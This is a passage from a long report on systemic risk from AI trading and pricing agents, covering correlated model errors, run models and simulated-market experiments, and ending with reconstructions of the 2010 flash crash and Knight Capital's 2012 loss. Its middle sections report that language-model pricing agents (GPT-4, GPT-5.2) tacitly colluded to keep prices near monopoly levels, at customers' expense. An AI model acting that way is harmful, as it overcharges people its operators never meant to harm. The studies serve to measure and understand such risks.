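If the correlation r between any two agents' errors is 0.3, and each agent's error has variance s², the variance of their average error is 0.37s² for ten agents and 0.30s² for 1,000. If the errors were unrelated, it would be 0.1s² and 0.001s². However many agents there are, their average is no more reliable than that of 1/r, or about 3.3, independent ones. The variance that remains as agents are added comes from their shared error, which, as Hadfield and Koh point out, does not cancel out in market prices.

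Nagaraj and Lee's point that more agents don't dilute a bad update rests on a similar proof about extreme losses. The proof assumes that each agent's loss comes partly from the update or another shock to the shared model and partly from the agent's own errors, which are independent of the shock and of other agents' errors. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

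Suppose a faulty update has a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and would cost every operator $100,000, while an operator's own errors cost it an average of $500 a year. The expected loss is $1,500 per operator a year. In the worst 5% of years, the average loss is about $20,500 per operator, whether there are thousands of operators or millions. If each operator instead had an independent 1% chance of a $100,000 fault, the average loss across many operators would be close to $1,500 every year. A fund covering independent faults could therefore charge each operator a little over $1,500 a year and almost always have enough. A fund covering the shared fault would need about $100,500 per operator in the year it occurred.

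The proof assumes that a shared shock exists, so it can't show how likely or how large one is. Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model, but by their own measure the benefit depends on how extreme a year one considers. If operators are split evenly between two models with independent faults, bad years become twice as common and half as severe. The average loss stays at $20,500 in the worst 5% of years but falls from $100,500 to about $51,000 in the worst 1%. The split also leaves half the agents working in nearly every bad year, which may matter more for keeping a market open.

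Nagaraj and Lee then let agents react to one another. Each agent's loss now includes a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss, perhaps because it copies what they do. This multiplies the average loss by 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 doubles it. A constant λ only enlarges existing risk, but if λ rises under stress, losses jump together even among agents built on entirely different models. If agents' own errors average $500, a rise in λ from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the average loss from $625 to $2,500. Nagaraj and Lee call this rise a conjecture. Herding experiments have examined whether agents follow others instead of their own information, but not whether λ rises under stress.

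### How alike different models are

Tests suggest that an operator who chooses a model from a less popular company to reduce common exposure often gains little independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

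*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models asked to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged about 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models were much less accurate, but their errors had a correlation of only about 0.2, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

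Adding five of the weaker judges to six leading ones doubled the group's effective size, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. An operator that chooses by accuracy would therefore not choose the more independent group.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 market scenarios and compared their trading orders. They first removed the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were so alike that averaging any number of such models would still leave at least about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. In a simulated market, the models' agreement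 brought prices closer to true value when their information was accurate, but pushed prices further from it when all the agents read the same false commentary.

Some of the measured similarity between models' errors comes from the questions rather than the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But if three good forecasters all give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all miss by 90 percentage points without sharing any flaw. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of one model failed together far more often than chance would predict. Mixing different models removed the shared failures that came from using copies, but the hard cases remained hard for all of them, and greater variety would do little about those.

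The results also vary by task and by pair of models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between rough numerical estimates from different small models, so 30 estimates were worth fewer than two independent ones. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. Choosing models whose errors are less correlated could therefore help, provided that someone measures the correlation on the task in question.

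Correlations between pairs of agents can also hide the risk that all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But suppose instead that there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first agent fails, only the second fails, only the third fails, or all three fail. Each agent still fails half the time, and the correlation between any two is still zero, but all three now fail together one time in four.

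*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examined 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed 5.2% of the maths problems, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be from about 3% to 8%.

Checking one model against others may not reveal a shared mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

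### Runs among fast agents

As in the invented bank run, agents can bring down a market without making any error. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model traders who must either run, by selling or withdrawing, or stay. The market can lose a share θ of its traders before there is a crisis. Running earns nothing. Staying costs c, and earns b if there is no crisis. Traders know θ only roughly and don't know what the others will do.

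In this type of model, the outcome depends on a trader who is undecided between running and staying. This trader treats every possible share of runners as equally likely, so if the market can survive losing a share θ of its traders, the chance of avoiding a crisis is θ. Staying costs c and returns b if there is no crisis, so its expected value is bθ − c, and traders run when θ is below c/b. If c is 50 and b is 100, a market that could survive losing 40% of its traders collapses anyway, because each trader expects too many of the others to leave. Each departure makes staying riskier for the rest, which economists call strategic complementarity.

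Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI agents would have more precise information than people. In their model, this doesn't change the threshold for running, but it makes behaviour more uniform, so a slight weakening of the market can switch nearly everyone from staying to running. Shared data have a larger effect. When traders rely heavily on a common signal, either a run or continued calm can be self-fulfilling, and even a small piece of coordinated misinformation could start a run.

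Speed raises the threshold of θ below which a run happens. Suppose a human trader who tries to leave succeeds with probability p, while an AI agent always succeeds. If AI agents make up a share μ of traders, the threshold is (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ], where the term in square brackets is the share of traders who would get out if everyone tried. With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 when all traders are human, 0.40 when half are AI agents and 0.50 when all are.

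This effect is not specific to AI. Better phone apps that raised human traders' chance of getting out from 0.6 to 0.8 would also raise the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40. But when half the traders are AI agents and everyone runs, the formula implies that all the AI agents get out, along with 60% of the humans. The remaining humans, a fifth of all traders, bear the loss. An operator that buys a faster agent is therefore partly paying to get out before them.

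Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to reduce everyday price swings while making extreme ones worse. This is more a judgement than a result, since their model contains a single decision and no everyday trading. They propose central-bank lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If AI agents can predict this lending, they have no reason to join a run that is profitable only if prices fall further. The lending might then rarely be needed, but the public would bear the risk.

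*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) adds a gradual decline in people's own skills as they rely on AI. In its model, a market that depends on similar AI systems can't regain its variety just by cutting AI use back to the level at which the problem began, because human judgement has become a poorer substitute.

### The missing measurements

Researchers have measured correlations mainly by testing models on set questions, whereas deployed agents have different instructions, tools and holdings. Those differences could make agents less alike, though reading the same news at the same moment could have the opposite effect. The strengths of the links between agents are still mostly guesses. Darius and colleagues, for example, identified risks by constructing scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system, without tracing connections between real agents.

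Near the threshold where each failure causes one more, a small measurement error can greatly change the predicted size of an outbreak. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of spreading faults, an outbreak among 100,000 agents reaches about ten of them on average if each failure causes 0.9 more, but can reach about 17,600 if each causes 1.1. A supervisor who estimates this rate at 1.0, give or take 10%, can't tell which outcome to prepare for.

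Records of past losses may not show who is responsible either. If many agents lose money at the same time, they may share a faulty model or have copied one another, and Nagaraj and Lee expect supervisors to have trouble telling the two causes apart. A faulty model would be a reason to charge the developer, while copying would be a reason to charge the operators, who write the agents' instructions. Any charge calculated from a network model would depend on which explanation the modeller assumed.

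## Experiments with agents in simulated markets

In a simulated market, researchers can tell whether agents are copying each other or share a fault by changing only the agents' model, instructions or information. They can also see exactly who gains and loses. The best-known experiments are about pricing, where the harm is overcharging rather than collapse.

### How pricing agents learn to overcharge

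In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two pricing agents compete for the same customers. Both used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. The situation was the pair of prices the two sellers had charged in the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices, so each agent's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell held an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation.

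In every period, the agent finds the row for the current situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random, since otherwise it would never learn what the other prices are worth. It then observes its profit and the new situation, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

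The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. In the main runs α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.32 and the best estimate in the new row is 6.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.2), or about 6.03. The agent chooses at random less often as it learns. It did so 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2% of the time after a million.

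Each unit cost the sellers 1. If each seller chose its best price for a single period, given the other's price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured how far profit rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). The agents reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings, and 85% in the main runs. When both settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78.

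By the paper's demand formula, if 1,000 shoppers face a price of 1.78 instead of 1.47, about 115 of them stop buying, and the 1,000 together are worse off by about 275. The sellers gain about 200 of this, and nobody gets the other 75.

High prices don't prove collusion, because an agent that has learned badly may have missed a chance to undercut its rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first agent's long-run profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Agents with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a price cut, and they charged close to the competitive price. Economists have also looked for collusion in real petrol prices and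 rents, but they can't force a petrol station to cut its price and observe how its rival responds.

Even in a market that never changed, agents with mid-range settings took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 19 months at one price change a minute. Extra competitors weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The profit measure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four.

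### The same market with language models

Agents built on language models need no such training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed this with GPT-4 in nearly the same market. Each run lasted only 300 periods. In every period, an agent read its costs, its recent sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. Its instructions made the user's long-run profit its top priority. The agents could not exchange messages and were not told that their competitor was also an AI agent.

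The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, while the other told it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. An operator might not realise that choosing between these two harmless-looking sentences affects what its customers pay.

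The agents' notes suggest a reason. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 (about one in 370) mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and resumed from there. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

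GPT-4 is long out of date, but Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 revision that their results hold for GPT-5.2, and when the sellers use different kinds of pricing agent or face uneven demand. They found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. These findings answer the objection that only slow, primitive learners collude. However, the same team ran the checks, and the main market still has only two sellers, the number at which Calvano and colleagues' agents colluded most.

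Unlike a crash, collusion keeps prices high and fairly steady, so the operators profit while third parties lose. In these experiments it arises without any agreement between the operators, but competition law usually targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", so prosecutors may at least expect operators to explain how their prices come about.

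Sellers also have no reason to prevent high prices, whereas members of an exchange that could collapse have a reason to protect it. Self-government of the kind Ostrom studied would therefore not help the sellers' customers.

Financial traders can collude this way too. In the simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), speculators that used Q-learning sustained profits above the competitive level. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has raised a similar concern, that a few sophisticated speculators could gain this way at the expense of other investors.

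### Agents that ignore the crowd

Trading agents could also make prices less stable by herding, or following others instead of their own information. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI models to repeat a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London. The traded asset was worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time, saw the earlier trades, and decided whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A simulated dealer adjusted the price after every trade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro each played all 32 traders in a separate run, and Hansen and Lee averaged the results.

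In one version, the best choice was always to buy on a good hint and sell on a bad one. The professionals planned to do exactly that in 46% of their decisions, and the language models in 61%. In another version, the dealer moved the price too little because the earlier traders might have known nothing, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee estimate that the professionals did so in about 6% of decisions, while the language models never did.

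The models mistakenly relied on their hints and ignored the trading history. In one case, the price stood at 62 after four purchases, one sale and one round without a trade. A trader who took that history into account would have valued the asset at 83 even with an unfavorable hint, and bought it. Claude 3.7 used only the hint, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell. This error makes prices more reliable for everyone else, because each trade adds new information, but it costs the agent's operator money.

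In a further test, Hansen and Lee told the agents at each step whether herding was the best choice. The agents then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Giving agents the role of a profit-seeking professional trader did not make them herd. No real operator could know exactly when herding is profitable, so the gain in practice would be smaller. Operators still have a reason to train this independence out of their agents, and a more capable model might use the trading history without being prompted. In either case, the market would lose the benefit of the agents' independence, which nobody had been paying for.

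Hansen and Lee also simulated 100 trades in a row by agents that behaved like the ones they had coached. In three-quarters of the runs, the final price was within about 0.13 of the asset's true value. In the worst run, misleading early hints set off a cascade, and the final price was wrong by almost 100. Such a market would look more accurate than a human one on most days, so it would be hard to persuade anyone to pay for protection against the occasional large errors.

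### Agents that leave too early

An agent in Hansen and Lee's market earns the difference between the asset's price and its true value, whatever the others do afterwards. But in a run, each departure reduces what is left for those who stay. *Ex Machina*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives the full results of the European Central Bank experiment with a simulated investment fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each. Thirty can leave early, and 20 always stay. An investor who leaves receives 1, and the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that money, the same loss as in the invented bank run. If nobody leaves, staying pays 2θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the fund's investments.

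When θ is above 0.5, all investors do better if everyone stays. When it is above about 0.77, staying is best for an investor even if all the others who can leave do so. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose θ is 0.6. If everyone stays, each investor gets 1.2. If all 30 who can leave do so, they get 1 each, and the 20 who stay get 0.75 each. By leaving, the 30 lose 0.2 each and cost each of the others 0.45.

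Q-learning agents handled the simplest version well, leaving only when θ was below about 0.56. Anand and colleagues then added the risk that the fund would fail by making θ the probability that its investments paid 2 rather than nothing. The average return was the same as before, but the agents now left whenever θ was below about 0.85. At 0.85, staying would have paid 1.1 on average even if all the others had left.

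This happens because the agents learn from individual outcomes rather than from averages. Suppose the other investors stay and the fund succeeds 80% of the time, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each failure lowers an agent's estimate of that value by a tenth. Five failures in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving. Such a run happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but training lasted 500,000 rounds. After the run, the agent leaves almost every time, so it rarely collects the evidence that would correct its estimate.

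The agents left less readily when they lost less from a failure. In one variation, investors who stayed received 0.75 after a failure and less after a success, so that the average didn't change. The agents then no longer left when staying was clearly best, at least within the 500,000 rounds. With an 80% chance of success, the payoff after a success falls from 2 to about 1.81. Investors in effect pay an insurance premium of 0.19 after each success, and no outsider has to contribute. In a real fund, somebody would have to hold those premiums until a failure occurred.

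Anand and colleagues also tested 30 copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The risk of failure hardly changed their decisions, because they calculated average payoffs correctly. But in the middle range, they disagreed about what the others would do. Some reasoned that everyone would see the benefit of staying, while others prepared for the worst or assumed that the rest would play safe. All 30 had the same instructions, and the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Tiny numerical differences between computations apparently led the copies to different conclusions.

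Giving the agents less exact information made them more predictable. Each agent received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ instead of its true value. They all reasoned that investors would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, which is about 0.57 by the paper's formula. Even agents that reason well therefore leave when θ is between 0.5 and 0.57, although everyone would be better off staying.

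Anand and colleagues contrast their Q-learning fund agents with ones that collude. Both depart from what theory predicts, but the colluding agents earn more as a result, while the fund agents earn less. An operator would probably notice and replace an agent that kept losing money, but it has no such reason to replace one that overcharges customers.

### Rules for self-interested traders

Researchers can also use simulated markets to compare rules. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a barter market with 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods. Making a unit reduced its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent could accept a trade, take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing in return. The researchers told each agent that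 it owed the others no loyalty and should maximise its own total gain. Over 200 rounds, they added 16 saboteurs that always cheated, until these made up nearly half the market.

The market ran once with only messages between agents and once under each of seven rules. The gains in the table are averages for the agents that were not saboteurs.

| Rule | Who pays for it | Gain per agent |
|---|---|---|
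| A mediator carries out trades | Nobody, because the software does it free | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop trading partners | Nobody directly | 1,352 |
| A regulator fines and suspends agents | Agents that break its rules | 1,288 |
| Messages only | Agents that others cheat | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | An agent in breach pays its partner 6 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | Nobody, because the software keeps them | 1,105 |
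| A complaints court | The complainant pays 1, a guilty agent 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | The punisher pays 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

Trade survived in all eight runs, and messages alone did better than four of the seven rules. The messages-only market had an informal system of reputation, because Ng and Shen's agents always met the same partners again and kept records of how each had behaved. The result does not necessarily contradict *CoopEval* (2026), in which Tewolde and colleagues found that every model they tested cheated when no formal mechanism was in place, since they counted repeated play as one of the mechanisms.

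The mediator did best because, when both sides used it, neither could cheat. It was also free, which no real clearing house or payment service could be. Agents sent about 58% of their 8,330 trades through it. Spread across those trades, its total advantage over messages alone was roughly 1.3 per trade. A fee of that size would erase the advantage, even if agents used the mediator just as often.

Rules that relied on victims to act did worst. Agents rarely filed complaints when they had to pay a fee and risked a fine if the complaint failed. Each agent also left punishment to the others, which is again the free-rider problem of enforcement. Contracts slowed trade. Agents made 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone, and they broke about a fifth of the contracts that came due. The regulator produced lower gains than the mediator but spread them much more evenly.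 Inequality was 0.07 under the regulator and 0.22 under the mediator, on a scale where 0 means complete equality.

The exact ranking deserves little weight because Ng and Shen ran each rule only once. They also ran the mediator against six versions of a smarter saboteur, and the agents' gains ranged from 1,350 to 1,773. The highest figure came from a saboteur whose instructions backfired and led it to help the others trade. Differences of 100 or 200 between rules may therefore mean little. The poor results for the court and for private punishment look more reliable, since both fell well below that range. Stability here means only that agents keep trading despite cheats. The experiment had no bank that could suffer a run and no asset price that could collapse.

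### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their markets' rules. Hansen and Lee's agents trade one unit at a time, in turn, and have no reason to leave before the others, so a run was almost impossible however they reasoned. In the fund, and in Fu and colleagues' simulated bank, where most episodes ended in failure, each departure hurts those who remain. Finding that agents don't herd in a market like Hansen and Lee's is therefore weak evidence that they won't run on a fund or a bank.

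The private signals in Hansen and Lee's market were also drawn independently, so their errors tended to cancel out. Agents that all read the same news could sell together even if they ignored one another, and the formula for common exposure implies that adding more agents would not remove their shared error. Hansen and Lee similarly argue that firms' signals will become more alike if firms use AI to interpret the news as well as to trade on it.

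How an agent learns also matters. The Q-learning agents knew only what had happened to them, while R1 received the payoff formula in its instructions. Few investors have such a formula, but R1 behaved much the same when the instructions described the fund in ordinary language. Removing every mention of funds and investing had a larger effect, and fewer agents chose the equivalent of leaving. This result and the sentence that raised prices in the pricing experiments suggest that operators influence collective outcomes through wording they may never have tested for that purpose.

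Most of these markets contained copies of a single model, and the choice of model made a large difference. In the version of the trading experiment where following the hint was always best, Llama 3 fully followed its hint in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%. The average of 61% is far from both figures and doesn't show what would happen if the two models traded with each other. Fish and colleagues tested markets where sellers used different models, but only as a check on their main results.

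All the models in these experiments except GPT-5.2 are now well behind those an operator would choose. This matters most for findings that depend on the models' mistakes. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while the newer and more capable Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. Newer models may also start using the trading history, and so lose their reluctance to herd. Findings that depend on profitable behaviour seem more likely to last, and the overcharging persisted from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

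Even with current models, markets this small would leave out much of what makes a crash expensive. No new sellers enter when profits are high. Nobody trades with borrowed money, so falling prices never force anyone to sell, and trouble in one market can't spread to another. The simulations also leave out the agents' operators, who in a real market would rewrite instructions or switch agents off, perhaps all at once.

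Public institutions are building a test that may fill some of these gaps. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Agents built on language models will manage portfolios in a simulated market, and the team will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether stress makes them more similar, and which interventions change this. The work on stress could help test Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that agents react more strongly to one another in a crisis. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report planned.

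## Reconstructions of crashes and outages, and who bore the losses

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within half an hour. Unlike in the simulated markets, trouble spread from one market to another, and firms hurriedly switched off their trading programs.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

That autumn, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint reconstruction. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of its summary. Investors had worried all day about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Since the morning, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had also shrunk from almost $6 billion to $2.65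 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by trading with one another, it would sell 3,600, even though no new buyer had appeared. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

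Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and seldom hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

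At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, pointed out in a speech, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, that half of the program's sales came after 2:45, during the recovery. The size of the order therefore can't explain the fall by itself.

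By then the trouble had reached the stock market, because traders who bought cheap futures sold the matching shares at the same time. Many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to restart them. Firms told the SEC in interviews that they had hit their limits on losses and positions and couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Some withdrew completely. Brokers that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending them to the public exchanges. According to SEC chairman Schapiro (2010), in the speech *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, the share of trading away from those exchanges fell from 30% to 10% during the worst of the crash.

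The exchanges received a flood of sell orders just as buyers were leaving. Shares in the household goods maker Procter & Gamble were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next. Berman found it hard to understand that buyers across the whole market could not come up with about $25 million to buy the shares at the 23% discount. Within five minutes the shares had risen by more than a quarter.

The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of the falling shares. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, orders then went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47, when futures were already recovering. Such prices came from placeholder quotes. Dealers required to quote prices at all times set these so far from the market that they expected nobody to trade at them.

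### Who lost on 6 May, and who paid

Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, and most prices were back to normal by 3:00. An investor who did nothing that afternoon lost little from the crash itself. People whose orders went through at the wrong moment lost the most. Many were small investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls below a set level. Schapiro cited an estimate that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of these orders. As an illustration, she assumed they all sold at 10% below the day's closing price, which would mean losses of over $200 million. An interviewer for the US radio programme Marketplace (2011) had also heard from listeners whose automatic sales left them with large tax bills, presumably because the shares had gained value since they bought them.

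People who kept their shares may have borne a smaller loss. *The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* examined companies with trades that the exchanges later cancelled because the prices were so extreme. Over the two days starting on 6 May, these companies' shares returned 1.77 percentage points less than expected, or $177 on a holding of $10,000.

After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the last price before the fall. This cancelled more than 20,000 share trades, and the SEC noted that several options exchanges cancelled some of theirs the next day. If a share was at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 would have got it back, while one who sold at $16.50 would have been $23.50 worse off with no remedy. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*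 reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

Cancellation could also hurt the firms that bought when others wouldn't. A firm that bought 1,000 of these shares at $10 and resold them at $30 expected to earn $20,000. If the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, the firm was left having sold 1,000 shares it didn't own, and it lost $10,000 when it bought them at $40. Firms told the investigators that they had worried about this during the crash, and many objected to the 60% line and the opaque way the exchanges had chosen it. Cancelling trades to protect some sellers therefore gave firms a reason not to buy during the crash, when buyers were already scarce.

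ICI's *SEC Chairman* (2011) quotes Schapiro as calling 6 May a "very profitable day" for high-frequency traders. Investors who had sold near the bottom mostly kept their losses unless their trades were cancelled. Regulators bore the cost of the investigation. The SEC put teams of 20 or more people on the interviews and needed about three months to combine the exchanges' records, which came in different formats. In June, before that work was finished, it approved automatic halts for individual shares in the S&P 500.

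### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributes the crash to a combination of a nervous market, a large order with no price limit, and other programs' reactions to that order. In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton agreed that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). Others have since argued about how much each factor mattered.

High-frequency traders were early suspects. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified every account trading the E-mini on 6 May and the three days before. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders and about 190 as slower market makers, which also buy and sell all day without holding much. As prices fell, the 16 changed their holdings as they had on the previous days. They tended to buy when prices rose and sell when prices fell, partly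 because they reacted to news faster than the market makers could update their offers. In the stock market, Berman's inquiry found that fast traders had not directly caused the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

The two groups could hardly have stopped it either. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, while long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more than long-term buyers bought in the 13 minutes before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang, in which being ready to trade at any moment costs money, so market makers choose to carry too little risk to absorb a sudden wave of selling. This resembles the underspending on public goods described earlier. A firm that keeps $25 million ready for the next collapse in a share like Procter & Gamble earns only its own trading profit, though its purchases protect everyone who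 has to sell that minute. The account data fit the model but don't prove it, because they show how much the firms held and not why.

The joint report's account of the futures market also drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other. Kirilenko and colleagues list several rival explanations. David Easley and colleagues measured an unusual imbalance between buying and selling hours before the fall, which would make the big order less important. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, so it could not have pushed the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

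In 2015 the US government named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead other traders. One of his programs typically placed five sell orders a little above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, usually within half a second, so that they would not be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling to come and lowered their prices, so Sarao could buy more cheaply. On 6 May he switched the program on about 14 times. While it ran, its orders made up over 20% of all offers to sell, on average.

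Kirilenko and colleagues' data could not have shown this, because they contained only completed trades and Sarao intended his orders never to be filled. False offers on that scale could well have discouraged buyers in a market that was already short of them. But he turned the program on about 3,650 times, including on the two days before the crash, and nothing similar happened on the other days. He pleaded guilty to a fraud that lasted from 2009 to 2014 and to spoofing on one day in March 2014, but he did not admit in the plea agreement to causing the crash.

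The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that Sarao's trades "may have contributed" to the crash. The judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in jail and helped the government identify other cheats. In a separate civil case, the CFTC (2016) sought more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban. According to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*, he had to hand over $12.9 million, equal to the gains he admitted for the whole scheme, and pay a penalty of twice that, $25.7 million. Both sums were based on his gains, so the court did not need to work out what his orders had cost anyone on 6 May.

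The test of whether replacing one participant would have prevented the loss identifies too many participants here. A price limit on the mutual fund's program might have prevented the crash, as might removing Sarao's orders or adding a few more buyers. Only Sarao had broken the law. MarketWatch identifies the fund company most people blamed as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets. The summary of the joint report does not accuse the company of any offence.

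### Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more money in 45 minutes than all the stop-loss investors of 2010 did in Schapiro's illustration. The firm had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and the new software reused the signal that used to switch it on. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the old function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading. It produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

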